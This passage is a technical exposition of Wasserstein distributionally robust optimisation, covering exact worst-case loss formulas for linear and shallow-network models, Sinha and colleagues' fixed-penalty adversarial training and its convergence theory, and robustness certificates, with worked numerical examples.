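
worst-case loss = average loss + ε · (Lipschitz constant of the loss).

The right-hand side is the simple certificate from the first section, which is valid for any loss because a unit of transport cannot raise the expected loss by more than the Lipschitz constant. Convexity makes it exact because the slope of a convex function never falls along a straight line. An adversary who moves probability far enough in the steepest direction therefore raises the loss by almost the full Lipschitz constant per unit of distance. The adversary moves only a tiny amount of probability that far, which keeps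 the total transport within the limit.

Without the limit on inputs, the formula gives a worst-case expected loss of 1 for the loss max(0, z − 1) with the data point at 0 and ε = 1, but no distribution in the ball reaches it. Moving 1% of the probability to 100 gives an expected loss of 0.99, and moving 0.1% to 1,000 gives 0.999. In the convex program, removing the limit makes σ_Ξ(v) infinite unless v = 0. This forces u = −1 and γ ≥ 1, so the minimum rises from ½ to 1.

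If the inputs are bounded, probability cannot be moved arbitrarily far. When no input can exceed B, the worst-case distribution in this example moves probability 1/B to B, giving a loss of (B − 1)/B. That is ½ for B = 2 and 0.9 for B = 10. Pixel values are bounded, so for images the formula for unbounded inputs is in general only an upper bound.

An exact formula can also be hard to evaluate. Kuhn and colleagues give the example of a convex loss that adds a linear function of z to the Euclidean length of a matrix times z. If the transport distance is the largest change in any coordinate, computing this loss's Lipschitz constant is NP-hard in general. The adversary's problem is then just as hard, even though the loss is convex and the formula is short.

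### Linear classifiers

With a linear model, the loss depends on the input x only through the score θ · x. The shortest displacement that changes the score by t has length |t|/‖θ‖\_\*, so the adversary only has to search over one number, t, however many coordinates x has. *Distributionally robust linear regression through the lens of adversarial training* (Stefansson, Vävinggren and Ribeiro, 2026) cites a general theorem of this kind by Shafiee and colleagues. The one-dimensional search may be non-convex, but it is far easier than a non-convex search over thousands of pixels.

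Logistic regression is the standard example, and Shafieezadeh-Abadeh and colleagues proposed a distributionally robust version in 2015. Let the label y be −1 or 1. The margin M = y θ · x is positive when the classifier is right, and the logistic loss is log(1 + e^(−M)). Its slope with respect to the margin approaches 1 in size for badly misclassified points, so its Lipschitz constant in x is ‖θ‖\_\*. If the labels are fixed, p = 1 and the inputs are unbounded, the worst-case loss is therefore

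average logistic loss + ε‖θ‖\_\*.

The same formula holds for the hinge loss max(0, 1 − M) used by support vector machines. Practitioners had long added a penalty on the size of θ to prevent overfitting, and Kuhn and colleagues present the formula as an explanation of that habit. The penalty guards against the distributions in the ball, and its weight is the ball's radius.

For θ = (3, 4), Euclidean distance and ε = 0.1, the dual norm is 5 and the added term is 0.5. If distance is instead the largest coordinate change, the dual norm is 3 + 4 = 7 and the term is 0.7. If distance is the sum of the coordinate changes, the dual norm is the larger entry, 4, and the term is 0.4.

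The added term is the same wherever the data lie, which can make it very conservative. Suppose the only data point has a margin of 2, which gives a loss of 0.127. Under Euclidean distance, the worst-case loss is 0.627. A pointwise adversary with the same ε can only reduce the margin from 2 to 1.5, which raises the loss to 0.201. To get close to 0.627, the order-1 adversary has to move a small fraction of the probability a long way. For example, moving 1% of it by a distance of 10 gives a loss of 0.606.

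### Logistic regression with label changes

If labels can be wrong, the adversary may also switch them. Kuhn and colleagues let κ be the cost of switching a label, so κ = ∞ gives fixed labels. The duality formula gives the worst-case loss for finite κ. If γ is below ‖θ‖\_\*, the surrogate is infinite, because moving x far enough can raise the loss above the transport penalty by any amount. If γ is at least ‖θ‖\_\*, moving x never raises the loss by more than the penalty, so the adversary either leaves the point alone or switches its label without moving x.

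Switching the label turns the margin M into −M, and it raises the logistic loss by exactly M. The worst-case loss is therefore the minimum over γ ≥ ‖θ‖\_\* of

γε + average over i of { log(1 + e^(−M_i)) + max(0, M_i − κγ) }.

The expression in braces is the larger of two convex functions of θ and γ, the original loss and the label-switched loss minus κγ, so training is still a convex problem.

Label changes matter if κ is less than the distance M_i/‖θ‖\_\* from some data point to the decision boundary. In the example with a margin of 2, this distance is 0.4. With κ = 0.2 and ε = 0.1, the minimum lies at γ = 10 and the worst-case loss is 1.127, compared with 0.627 for fixed labels. The adversary uses the whole budget to switch the label for half of the probability. It gains most from switching the labels of confidently classified points, because this raises the loss most for the same amount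 of the budget.

### Squared errors and the square-root lasso

The squared error of a linear regression, (θ · x − y)², has an infinite worst-case loss for p = 1, like z² in the previous section. Stefansson and colleagues point out that the same is true for every p below 2, unless θ is zero.

At p = 2, the transport cost grows as fast as a quadratic loss. Kuhn and colleagues give an exact program for any quadratic loss with Euclidean distance and unbounded inputs, including losses that curve upwards in some directions and downwards in others. The program is semidefinite, meaning a convex program with matrix constraints, and can be solved in polynomial time. It works because subtracting γ times the squared distance reduces the curvature equally in every direction, so a large enough γ makes the inner problem concave. For example, with the loss z², a single data point at 1 and ε = ½, the best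 penalty is γ = 3 and the worst-case loss is 2.25, which is the loss at 1.5.

For linear regression with fixed outputs y, Stefansson and colleagues prove a simpler formula that covers every order from p = 2 to p = ∞. Let r_i be the error of the model on data point i. The worst-case loss is the largest value of

(1/n) · [(|r_1| + t_1‖θ‖\_\*)² + … + (|r_n| + t_n‖θ‖\_\*)²]

over distances t_i ≥ 0 whose p-th powers average at most ε^p. For p = ∞, this means that every t_i is at most ε. The adversary moves each point by t_i in the direction that makes its error worse.

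The formula moves data points only as a whole, whereas with the loss max(0, z − 1) the adversary did best by splitting the point. The difference lies in what each additional unit of budget achieves. Spending b on point i moves it by b^(1/p), and the loss becomes

r_i² + 2|r_i|‖θ‖\_\* b^(1/p) + ‖θ‖\_\*² b^(2/p).

For p ≥ 2, neither exponent of b exceeds 1, so the loss is concave in b. Giving two parts of the same point unequal amounts of the budget therefore has no advantage.

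For p = 2, the adversary does best by choosing each t_i in proportion to |r_i|, and the worst-case loss is

(√(average of r_i²) + ε‖θ‖\_\*)².

Suppose the errors are 1 and 7, with θ = (3, 4), ε = 0.1 and Euclidean distance as before. The average squared error is 25. The adversary moves the points by 0.02 and 0.14, which raises the average to (5 + 0.5)² = 30.25. For p = ∞, each point moves by 0.1 and the average rises to 29.25.

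If distance is instead measured by the largest coordinate change, ‖θ‖\_\* is the sum of the absolute coefficients. Minimising the expression for p = 2 then gives the square-root lasso, an established method that penalises this sum and so sets many coefficients to zero. Stefansson and colleagues credit the connection with Wasserstein balls to Blanchet, Kang and Murthy. Unlike the ordinary lasso, the square-root lasso has a good penalty weight that does not depend on the size of the noise in y, which is usually unknown. The 2026 paper proves that this independence from the noise level holds for every p from 2 to ∞. With bounded inputs, a radius proportional to √(log m / n), where m is the number of inputs, works at any noise level.

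Stefansson, Vävinggren and Ribeiro also identify the radius at which the robust model stops using its inputs. In the simplest case, y equals a single input x whose mean square is 1. For p = 2, the worst-case loss is (|1 − θ| + ε|θ|)². The correct coefficient, θ = 1, minimizes this loss when the radius ε is below 1, and θ = 0 minimizes it when ε is above 1. Training with too large a radius therefore produces a model that is perfectly robust because its predictions don't depend on x.

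Their simulations used ten inputs, five with a true coefficient of 3, and orders p = 2, 3, 6 and ∞. The gap between the fitted and true predictions on the training inputs shrank in proportion to 1/n, as they had predicted for uncorrelated inputs, and depended little on p. The robust fit recovered the true coefficients in these simulations, but they did not test it on shifted data.

### Shallow networks as linear regression

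*Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Shallow Convex Neural Networks* (Pallage and Lesage-Landry, 2024) extends the exact formula to networks with one hidden layer of ReLU units. It uses a result by Pilanci and Ergen that turns the training of such networks into a convex problem. Each hidden unit is on for some training inputs and off for the others, and a fixed set of inputs allows only finitely many on-off patterns. Once the patterns are fixed, the network's output on the training data is linear in its weights, and linear conditions keep the weights consistent with the patterns.

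There are usually too many patterns to list, so the method draws random vectors s_1, …, s_P before training. Pattern i is on for an input x if x · s_i ≥ 0. The expanded input has one block for each pattern, which contains a copy of x if the pattern is on and zeros if it is off. For example, if there are three patterns and only the first and third are on, the blocks are (x, 0, x). The program includes these blocks twice, once for units that add to the output and once for units that subtract from it.

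If the loss is the absolute error, training is now a linear regression on the expanded inputs with extra linear constraints. The formula for convex losses with p = 1 therefore applies, so the robust objective is the average absolute error plus ε times the dual norm of the weights. A solver can find the global minimum of this objective, which is unusual for a neural network. But if training uses only a sample of patterns, that minimum may not give the best possible network.

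The Wasserstein ball now surrounds the expanded inputs instead of the original data, and distances there can be very different. Suppose x = (1, 0.01) and s = (0, 1), so the pattern is on. Changing x to (1, −0.01) moves it only 0.02, but this switches the pattern off and replaces both copies of x with zeros, which moves the expanded input a Euclidean distance of about 1.41. A small ball around the expanded input therefore leaves out some tiny changes to the original one. The ball also contains points where the copies of x differ from each other, which no real input can produce. So the exact worst-case loss in the expanded space does not certify robustness against an adversary who alters x.

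Pallage and Lesage-Landry add a separate check on the original inputs, which finds the largest change in output that a small perturbation can cause anywhere in the input space. The check is a mixed-integer program that uses on-off variables to represent the patterns. The time to solve such programs can grow exponentially. On a building energy-efficiency dataset, the largest change was in the millions for some weakly regularised networks, partly because of how the outputs were rescaled. A larger radius generally made the network more stable but less accurate.

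Their other experiments tested resistance to corrupted training data:

- **Synthetic functions.** They sampled 2,000 points from each of four functions, corrupted up to 40% of the training points and tested on clean data. When only the training data contained outliers, the robust network did about as well as an ordinarily regularised convex network and a deep network, and best on one function. When the data for tuning the settings contained outliers too, its error stayed low without always being the lowest, and at 40% corruption linear models became competitive.
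- **Energy use in Montréal.** They predicted the hourly consumption of 16 buildings. The robust network had a lower mean absolute error than a Gaussian process, a standard statistical method, on 10 of them.

No adversary altered the test inputs in either experiment. The ordinarily regularised network gave similar results, and the robust objective is itself a form of regularisation, so it is also hard to attribute the benefit to the Wasserstein ball.

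The method handles networks with one hidden layer and a single output. It takes longer to solve as the network and dataset grow, and Pallage and Lesage-Landry kept to fewer than 300 neurons and 3,000 samples. They do not yet have a version that runs on graphics processors.

### What fails for a deep network

The duality formula holds for deep networks, but none of these shortcuts for the search over inputs does. The score is not linear in x, so the search does not reduce to one number. The loss isn't convex in x either, since a network can subtract one ReLU unit from another. With three units it can compute

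b(x) = max(0, x) − 2 max(0, x − 1) + max(0, x − 2),

which rises from 0 at x = 0 to 1 at x = 1 and falls back to 0 at x = 2. If this is the loss and the data point is at 0, the Lipschitz formula with ε = 3 gives 3, although the loss never exceeds 1. The steep part of the loss is too short for the long journeys that make the formula exact.

A different problem with concave pieces is that their number can grow exponentially with the number of inputs. The function b is the larger of 0 and the concave function min(x, 2 − x), so two pieces are enough, but the sum b(x_1) + … + b(x_m) needs 2^m. At points whose coordinates are all 1 or −1, the loss is the number of 1s. Halfway between two of these points, the coordinates on which they differ are 0 and add nothing to the loss, so the loss is below the average of its values at the two points. A concave function that matched the loss at both points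 would be at least that average at the midpoint, and so would exceed the loss there. Each of the 2^m points therefore needs its own piece. With 20 inputs, a network of 60 ReLU units needs more than a million pieces. Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn extend their method to sums of maxima, which suits this example, but a deep network feeds such sums into further ReLU units.

One could also treat the whole loss as a single piece. The program would then need the conjugate, which is the largest value of w · z + ℓ(z) over all z, and finding it is the same kind of non-concave search as the inner maximisation. The inequality behind the program does not require concavity, so any upper bound on this maximum gives a certificate for a deep network, though not necessarily an exact one.

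## Training with a fixed price on perturbations

The duality formula starts from a chosen radius ρ and looks for the penalty γ that makes the bound exact. That γ may be so low that the inner maximisation is intractable. Sinha and colleagues avoid this by working in the other direction. They fix γ before training and give up the choice of radius. Once γ is fixed, the term γρ is a constant that has no effect on the best θ, so they drop it and minimise the average robust surrogate

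F(θ) = (1/n) · [φ_γ(θ; Z1) + … + φ_γ(θ; Zn)].

F(θ) is also the largest value of E_P[ℓ(θ; Z)] − γ W_c(P, Pn) over all distributions P. Only the penalty term γ W_c(P, Pn) now limits the adversary, so a larger γ leads to smaller perturbations.

When γ is fixed, training determines the radius, so it can't be chosen in advance. Suppose the model is a single number θ that should match the data, the loss is ½(θ − z)², the transport cost is ½(z − z0)² and γ = 2. The adversary's best move from a data point z0 is to 2z0 − θ, which doubles the error. With z0 = 1 and θ = 0, it moves the point to 2, at a cost of 0.5, which is the achieved radius. Once training has raised θ to 0.2, it moves the point only to 1.8, and the radius falls to 0.32 although γ is the same. Anyone who needs a particular radius has to train with several values of γ and see which one comes closest.

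### Why a high penalty makes the search easy

The method works because of an inequality that combines two facts about curvature. The first is about the loss. If its gradient in z changes at a rate of at most L, then it cannot rise above its tangent by more than a parabola of curvature L:

ℓ(θ; z') ≤ ℓ(θ; z) + ∇ℓ(θ; z) · (z' − z) + (L/2) ‖z' − z‖².

The second is about the transport cost. Sinha and colleagues require it to be 1-strongly convex, which means that it rises above its tangent by at least a parabola of curvature 1:

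c(z', z0) ≥ c(z, z0) + ∇c(z, z0) · (z' − z) + ½ ‖z' − z‖².

Let h(z) = ℓ(θ; z) − γ c(z, z0) be the function that the adversary maximises. Subtracting γ times the second inequality from the first gives

h(z') ≤ h(z) + ∇h(z) · (z' − z) − ((γ − L)/2) ‖z' − z‖².

If γ is greater than L, the last term is negative for every z' other than z, and h is strongly concave. If the gradient of h is zero at some point, the inequality implies that h is lower at every other point. So h has only one stationary point, its global maximum. The loss can still have many peaks and valleys, as long as its curvature never exceeds L. At γ = L, h is still concave, but its maximum may be flat.

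The threshold for γ depends on how the cost is scaled. Half the squared Euclidean distance has curvature 1, so the condition is γ > L. The full squared distance has curvature 2, so the last term contains 2γ − L instead of γ − L, and the condition is γ > L/2. This difference is easy to miss in the 2017 paper, which states its theorems for a 1-strongly convex cost but uses the squared distance in its experiments. If labels are fixed, only the curvature in the input x matters.

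With half the squared distance as the cost, gradient ascent takes a simple form. A step of size 1/γ replaces z with

z0 + ∇ℓ(θ; z)/γ.

The gradient of the loss changes at a rate of at most L, so each step multiplies the distance to the worst point by at most L/γ. If γ = 2L, ten steps cut the distance by a factor of at least 1,024. The formula also gives the size of the worst perturbation, which is the size of the loss gradient at the worst point divided by γ.

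### One loss at two penalties

Consider the loss sin z + 0.2z with one data point at 0 and the cost z²/2. The second derivative of the loss is −sin z, so L = 1.

At γ = 2, the adversary maximises sin z + 0.2z − z², which is strongly concave. Starting from 0, gradient ascent with step size ½ gives 0.600, 0.513, 0.536 and 0.530, and converges to about 0.531. The loss there is 0.613 and the penalty is 0.282, so the robust surrogate is 0.331.

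At γ = 0.02, the adversary maximises sin z + 0.2z − 0.01z². The penalty is now too weak to flatten the waves in the loss, and the function has several peaks:

| Peak at z ≈ | Value |
|---|---|
| 1.74 | 1.30 |
| 7.90 | 1.95 |
| 14.06 | 1.83 |

Ascent in small steps from the data point stops at the first peak, because reaching the highest peak would require crossing a valley where the value falls to about −0.29. It therefore gives a surrogate value of 1.30 instead of the true 1.95, and nothing in the computation shows that the result is a third too low.

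The condition γ > L is sufficient but not necessary. At γ = 0.5, the function is not concave, because it curves upwards between z = −2.62 and z = −0.52. It still has only one stationary point, at about z = 1.17, and ascent finds it.

The guarantee covers only short distances. At γ = 1, the limit of strong concavity, the worst point is 0.86 from the data point. Allowing the adversary to move points farther corresponds to a lower γ, so Sinha and colleagues claim guarantees only for small to moderate amounts of robustness.

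### The training loop

Training repeats three steps, starting from some initial θ:

1. Draw a data point z0 at random.
2. Starting from z0, run gradient ascent on h until the value is within ε of the maximum. Call the result ẑ.
3. Replace θ with θ − α ∇_θ ℓ(θ; ẑ), where α is the step size. If θ has to stay within some set, move it back to the nearest point of that set.

The third step is an ordinary stochastic gradient step with ẑ in place of the data point. It treats ẑ as fixed, even though the worst point depends on θ. This works because h is flat at its maximum, so a small movement of the worst point has no first-order effect on the surrogate. In the example with loss ½(θ − z)² and γ = 2, the surrogate is (θ − z0)², whose derivative is 2(θ − z0). The third step computes θ − ẑ with ẑ = 2z0 − θ, which is also 2(θ − z0).

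Strong concavity matters here too. It makes the worst point unique and stops it from jumping when θ changes slightly. Sinha and colleagues prove that the gradient of the surrogate changes with θ at a rate of at most

L_φ = L_θθ + L_θz L_zθ / (γ − L).

L_θθ and L_θz limit how fast the loss's gradient in θ changes when θ and z change, and L_zθ limits how fast its gradient in z changes when θ changes. In the same example, these three constants and L all equal 1. The formula gives L_φ = 2 at γ = 2, which is exactly the second derivative of (θ − z0)², and L_φ = 11 at γ = 1.1, which is also exact. A penalty barely above the threshold therefore allows larger perturbations but makes the surrogate much more sharply curved in θ, so training needs smaller steps.

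### What the convergence theorem guarantees

Theorem 2 in the 2017 paper covers losses that are not convex in θ. It assumes the cost and smoothness conditions above, with γ > L and Euclidean distances. Let Δ be at least the amount by which F at the start of training exceeds its lowest possible value, and let σ² limit the average squared error of the gradient from a single random data point. With the constant step size α = √(2Δ/(L_φσ²T)), the theorem states that after T rounds

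average of E‖∇F(θ)‖² over the rounds ≤ σ √(8 L_φ Δ / T) + 2 L_θz² ε / (γ − L).

The first term shrinks like 1/√T, the usual rate for stochastic gradient descent on a smooth non-convex function. Halving the size of the gradient divides its square by four, which takes 16 times as many rounds. Since L_φ multiplies 1/T, going from γ = 2 to γ = 1.1 in the example above takes 5.5 times as many rounds for the same bound, if σ and Δ stay the same. The constants in the printed proof are imprecise, and the proof requires α to be below 1/L_φ, so the rate is more informative than the exact number 8.

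The second term comes from stopping the ascent early, and it doesn't shrink as T grows. By strong concavity, a point whose value is within ε of the maximum lies within √(2ε/(γ − L)) of the worst point. The gradient in the third step is therefore off by at most L_θz times that distance. For L_θz = 1 and ε = 0.001, the term is 0.002 when γ − L = 1 and 0.02 when γ − L = 0.1. More ascent steps reduce the term quickly, because each step shrinks the remaining distance by a constant factor.

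The theorem does not guarantee a global minimum. The gradient can also be small near a poor local minimum or a saddle point, which is a minimum in some directions and a maximum in others. The theorem also bounds only the average over all rounds, so it shows that at least one round had a small gradient, not necessarily the last. Sinha and colleagues note that if the loss is convex in θ, one can solve the penalised problem itself at a rate of 1/√T.

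They say that moderate robustness comes at "essentially no computational or statistical cost" for smooth losses. The computational part of this claim concerns the convergence rate, and each round takes longer than in ordinary training. In a simple TensorFlow implementation, their method took 5 to 10 times as long as ordinary stochastic gradient training, about the same as other forms of adversarial training. They used 15 ascent steps for each data point, and each step needs the network's gradient with respect to its input.

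### Networks and costs that the theorem leaves out

A ReLU network has no finite L, because its slope jumps at each kink, so gradient ascent can miss the worst perturbation. For example, suppose the loss is max(0, z), the data point is at −0.1, the cost is half the squared distance and γ = 2. The loss is flat at the data point, so gradient ascent never moves and gives a surrogate of 0. But moving to 0.4 gives a loss of 0.4 for a penalty of 0.25, so the true surrogate is 0.15. Raising γ makes the error smaller but doesn't rule it out, because for any γ, a data point at −1/(4γ) has a true surrogate of 1/(4γ) while gradient ascent still gives 0.

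The slope of the exponential linear unit (ELU) rises smoothly to 1, without a kink, and its curvature never exceeds 1. If the loss in this example is an ELU instead of a ReLU, the slope at −0.1 is about 0.90, so the ascent moves right and finds the worst point at 0.4. Sinha and colleagues also name sigmoid units as a replacement for ReLUs. Their outputs follow a smooth S-shaped curve between 0 and 1, and their curvature is also bounded.

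Even with smooth units, L grows with the network's weights. The theorem assumes that a single L holds for all values of θ, with no limit on θ, and ELU networks do not satisfy this in general. For these networks, the guarantee holds only while the weights stay in a range where L is below the chosen γ.

The transport cost can also fail the conditions. Much of the work on adversarial examples limits the largest change in any coordinate (the ∞-norm), which suggests using the square of that change as the cost. Moving a data point from (0, 0) to any of (1, ½), (1, 0) and (1, −½) then has a cost of 1. The penalty is constant on the segment joining these points, so if the loss curves upwards there, h does too, however large γ is.

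Plain gradient ascent is slow for this cost because the penalty acts only on the coordinates tied for the largest change. Sinha and colleagues offer a heuristic, without a convergence guarantee, that takes a gradient step on the loss alone and then caps every coordinate's displacement at a common value, which it computes by sorting the displacements.

The plain distance used for order-1 Wasserstein balls fails for a similar reason. It grows linearly in any direction away from the data point, so it has no curvature in that direction to offset the curvature of the loss.

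### Later work on weaker conditions

Strong concavity is still a common assumption. For example, *Wasserstein Robust Performative Prediction via Lagrangian Relaxation* (2026) assumes a strongly concave inner problem for performative prediction, where a model's predictions change the data it later encounters. The paper lists a large enough penalty as one way to satisfy the assumption.

A weaker requirement is the Polyak–Łojasiewicz (PL) condition. It asks for some μ > 0 such that, for every z,

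½ ‖∇h(z)‖² ≥ μ (max h − h(z)).

Under this condition, the gradient can be zero only at a global maximum, so ascent cannot get stuck at a lower peak. The function may still curve upwards in places. The loss sin z + 0.2z meets the condition at γ = 0.5, where the function is not concave but has a single stationary point. The same loss fails the condition at γ = 0.02, because the gradient is zero at z = 1.74, where the function is 0.65 below its maximum.

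*Worst-case generation via minimax optimization in Wasserstein space* (Cheng, Xie and colleagues, 2025) analyses the penalised problem under this condition, and also assumes that each data point has a unique worst perturbation. Its method keeps a perturbed copy of every data point and, in each round, takes one ascent step for the copies and one descent step for θ. If each round uses exact averages over the data distribution, the method brings the gradient of the robust objective below ε in a number of rounds proportional to 1/ε². The paper writes the penalty as 1/(2γ) times the squared distance, so a large γ there means a low price.

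For small γ, the theory therefore holds only if the PL condition does, which the paper assumes rather than derives from the loss. Cheng and colleagues' statement that the theory covers all values of γ depends on this assumption. They call it "somewhat strong" and suggest that a version averaged over the data might be enough. They also still need a smooth loss and guarantee only stationary points.

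Updating the copies and θ together can also save computation. On a regression problem with 200 two-dimensional points, Cheng and colleagues compared their method with one that solves the inner problem almost exactly in every round. Both reached the same stationary point. At the higher of two prices, their method needed 751 evaluations of the gradient with respect to the inputs, and the other needed 1,078. The difference is modest because the other method started each search from its previous answer, so after a while one evaluation per round was nearly enough.

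They also study the reverse order, in which the model adapts quickly and the adversary slowly. One result for this version needs no concavity in z, but they assume that the average loss over the perturbed data is strongly convex in θ throughout training. Reversing the order can change the solution, though the two problems have the same stationary points.

Lu and Wang (2025), in *A first-order method for nonconvex–nonconcave minimax problems under a local Kurdyka–Łojasiewicz condition*, use an even weaker condition. They assume a generalised version of the PL inequality only at points whose value is close enough to the maximum, and the region where it holds may shrink as training approaches a stationary point. They prove that their method still finds an approximate stationary point. The method starts each inner search from the previous answer, which helps to keep the search in that region.

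A local condition of this kind can hold for sin z + 0.2z even at γ = 0.02. The highest peak exceeds the next one by 0.12, so the points within 0.1 of the maximum all lie around z = 7.90, where the function is well behaved. But ascent from the data point never reaches this region, so a method that starts at the data still needs some way to find the highest peak before the local condition can help.

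In *Generative Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2026), the guarantee for the inner problem assumes that some procedure supplies a global maximiser, because here too gradient ascent may not find one.

### Smoothing the maximum

Smoothing removes the need for any concavity in z. Liu, Khan and colleagues (2025), in *A stochastic smoothing framework for nonconvex minEmax problems*, replace the maximum of h with

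μ · log( average of e^(h(z)/μ) over inputs z drawn at random from the allowed set ).

The exponential gives most of the weight to high values, and the expression rises to the true maximum as μ falls to zero. For sin z + 0.2z at γ = 0.02, with inputs between −20 and 20, it is about 1.59 at μ = 0.1 and about 1.90 at μ = 0.01. Both are closer to the true 1.95 than the 1.30 from gradient ascent, because the average includes every peak. *Entropic smoothing and gradient approximation for Wasserstein distributionally robust optimization* (2025) uses a related smoothing for losses that are smooth in z.

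The smoothing is partly a remedy for unreliable gradients. Liu and colleagues warn that a nearly optimal perturbation can give a badly wrong gradient for θ. For example, suppose h has one peak of height θ and another of height 0.001 − θ. At θ = 0, the second peak is the maximum, so training should raise θ to lower it. An ascent that stops at the first peak is only 0.001 below the maximum, but the gradient there has the opposite sign, so training lowers θ and raises the maximum. Strong concavity prevents this because a nearly optimal point must be close to the optimal one.

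Their method also keeps the chosen radius. It minimises γρ plus the average smoothed surrogate jointly over θ and γ, and decreases μ towards zero during training. The sets of allowed inputs and parameters must be closed and bounded. The loss only has to be Lipschitz continuous in z, so it can have kinks as a function of the input, but it must be smooth in θ. The theory therefore does not cover ReLU networks, which also have kinks as a function of their weights.

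The guarantee is a weaker one, Goldstein stationarity, which means that some weighted average of gradients at points close to the final θ is nearly zero. Liu and colleagues need on the order of 1/ε⁴ rounds, up to logarithmic factors, to bring both the averaged gradient and the points' distance from the final θ down to the order of ε.

That count assumes an accurate estimate of the gradient of the smoothed maximum, and the difficulty of the inner problem reappears in computing that estimate. In one dimension, a fine grid is enough. With 784 pixels between 0 and 1, their general bound on the smoothing error falls to 0.1 only when μ is below about 4 millionths. Almost all the weight can then lie in a tiny part of the input space that random draws rarely hit. They discuss special cases in which good estimates are available, and more elaborate sampling methods for the rest. Even when estimated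 perfectly, the smoothed value is at or below the true surrogate, so it can guide training but is not an upper bound on the worst-case loss.

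## From the trained model to a certificate

Fixed-penalty training produces a model and, for every data point, a worst perturbation. Together they give an upper bound on the model's worst-case loss at every radius, including radii that nobody chose before training. By the weak duality argument, any γ ≥ 0 gives

worst-case loss at radius ρ ≤ γρ + average of φ_γ(θ; Z_i).

The right-hand side is the certificate that Sinha and colleagues propose. For fixed θ and γ, the average surrogate is constant, so the certificate is a straight line in ρ with slope γ.

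### Where the bound is exact

Let z_i\* be the point that maximises the loss minus the penalty, starting from the data point Z_i. The achieved radius ρ̂ is the average transport cost of these moves:

ρ̂ = (1/n) · [c(z_1\*, Z_1) + … + c(z_n\*, Z_n)].

At this radius the certificate equals the worst-case loss. The distribution that puts probability 1/n on each z_i\* lies in the ball of radius ρ̂, so the worst-case loss over that ball is at least this distribution's expected loss. By the definition of the surrogate, the loss at z_i\* is φ_γ(θ; Z_i) + γ c(z_i\*, Z_i), so the expected loss is the average surrogate plus γρ̂. This sum is the certificate at ρ̂, which the worst-case loss cannot exceed.

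The loss sin z + 0.2z from the previous section, with one data point at 0 and the cost z²/2, shows how the bound behaves at other radii. At γ = 2, the worst point is 0.531 and the surrogate is 0.331. The achieved radius is 0.531²/2, or about 0.141, and the certificate there is 2 × 0.141 + 0.331 = 0.613, which is the loss at the worst point. Elsewhere the line lies above the true worst-case loss:

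| Radius ρ | Certificate at γ = 2 | True worst-case loss | γ that makes the certificate exact |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.431 | 0.374 | 3.64 |
| 0.141 | 0.613 | 0.613 | 2.00 |
| 0.3 | 0.931 | 0.854 | 1.18 |
| 0.366 | 1.063 | 0.926 | 1.00 |

The last column shows that the penalty used for certification can differ from the one used for training. For a model trained at γ = 2, the certificate for ρ = 0.3 can be computed at γ = 1.18 by rerunning the inner maximisation with that penalty. The last row is the limit at which the inner problem is certain to be concave. Concavity requires γ ≥ 1 here, so this guarantee applies to exact certificates only up to a radius of about 0.37. Beyond that, the γ = 2 line still gives a valid bound, but the bound loosens as the radius grows.

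A large achieved radius doesn't mean a model is robust. At a fixed γ, the adversary moves points far when the loss rises steeply around them, so a more stable model has a smaller achieved radius. If the loss doesn't depend on the input, the achieved radius is zero, although no perturbation can increase the loss.

### From the training sample to the population

To cover the population distribution P0, Sinha and colleagues add the error term mentioned in the first section. Their Theorem 3 assumes that the absolute value of the loss never exceeds M for any parameters and any input. With probability at least 1 − e^(−t),

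worst-case loss around P0 at radius ρ ≤ γρ + average of φ_γ(θ; Z_i) + ε_n(t)

for all θ, ρ and γ at once. At the achieved radius, the first two terms equal the worst-case loss around the sample, so the only slack left in the inequality is the error term ε_n(t).

The error term depends on a covering number, which measures how many really different models the class contains. It is the size of the smallest set of models such that, for every model in the class, the set contains one with nearly the same loss on every possible input. Suppose a model has one parameter between 0 and 1, and the loss changes by no more than the parameter does. Then ten models, with parameters 0.05, 0.15 and so on up to 0.95, are enough to match every model's loss to within 0.05. With d such parameters, such a grid has 10^d models. The error term contains the square root of the logarithm of the covering number, so it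 grows like √d.

The adversary doesn't increase this number. If the losses of two models differ by at most 0.05 on every input, their surrogates also differ by at most 0.05, because subtracting the same penalty from both and taking the maximum cannot widen the gap. The rate therefore doesn't depend on the number of input coordinates, unlike the amount by which the ball must grow to contain the population.

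Corollary 1 gives a more concrete error term for a model with d parameters. It assumes that the loss changes with θ at a rate of at most G and that its size is at most M0 for some particular choice of θ. Let D be the largest distance between two allowed parameter vectors, and let M = GD + M0. Then

ε_n(t) = b1 M √(d/n) + b2 M √(t/n),

where b1 and b2 are constants whose values the paper doesn't give. The printed version has √M instead of M in the first term. That cannot be right, because multiplying every loss by 100 multiplies the sampling error by 100 as well.

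Sinha and colleagues consider such bounds too large for security-critical uses, and a rough calculation shows why. For a network with a million weights, each between −1 and 1, and 60,000 training images, √(d/n) is about 4.1 and D is 2,000. Even if G is only 1, the first term is more than 8,000 times b1. A classifier that assigns equal probability to ten classes has a logarithmic loss of 2.3, so a bound in the thousands gives no information about the network. Sinha and colleagues name margin-based measures of complexity as a possible replacement for covering numbers.

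Theorem 4 shows that the achieved radius, which is the average transport cost of the worst perturbations, is nearly the same on the training sample as on the population, for all θ at once. For d parameters, the gap shrinks like √(d/n). Under strong concavity, a change in θ moves the worst perturbation by at most L_zθ/(γ − L) times that change, so a bound proved on a finite grid of parameter settings extends to the settings in between. The grid must become finer as γ approaches L. Reducing γ − L from 1 to 0.1, for example, requires a grid ten times as fine in every direction.

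The theorem requires inputs of bounded size and either a transport cost or a loss that changes at a bounded rate. It implies that, if the sample is large enough, an adversary that moves the training images only slightly at a given γ will also move new images only slightly. The theorem doesn't reduce the error term in Theorem 3.

### Certifying a set of test examples

The duality formula holds for any reference distribution, including the empirical distribution of a test set. Sinha and colleagues use this to avoid covering numbers altogether. For every γ and ρ,

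average over test examples of the largest loss at a cost of up to ρ ≤ worst-case loss around the test set at radius ρ ≤ γρ + average surrogate on the test set.

The left side is the average loss under a pointwise adversary, who can perturb each example at a transport cost of at most ρ, so the certificate also covers that adversary.

Suppose the loss is sin z + 0.2z, the cost is half the squared distance, and there are two test examples, at 0 and 1.7. Their average loss is 0.666. At γ = 2, the adversary moves the first example to 0.53 and the second, which is already near a peak of the loss, only to 1.72. The achieved radius is 0.071, and both the worst-case loss and the certificate at that radius are 0.973. A pointwise adversary with the same limit can move each example by up to 0.376 and reaches an average loss of only 0.888, because it cannot use the budget left over from the second example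 to move the first one further. So a certificate that is exact for the ball can still be higher than the worst loss a pointwise adversary can cause.

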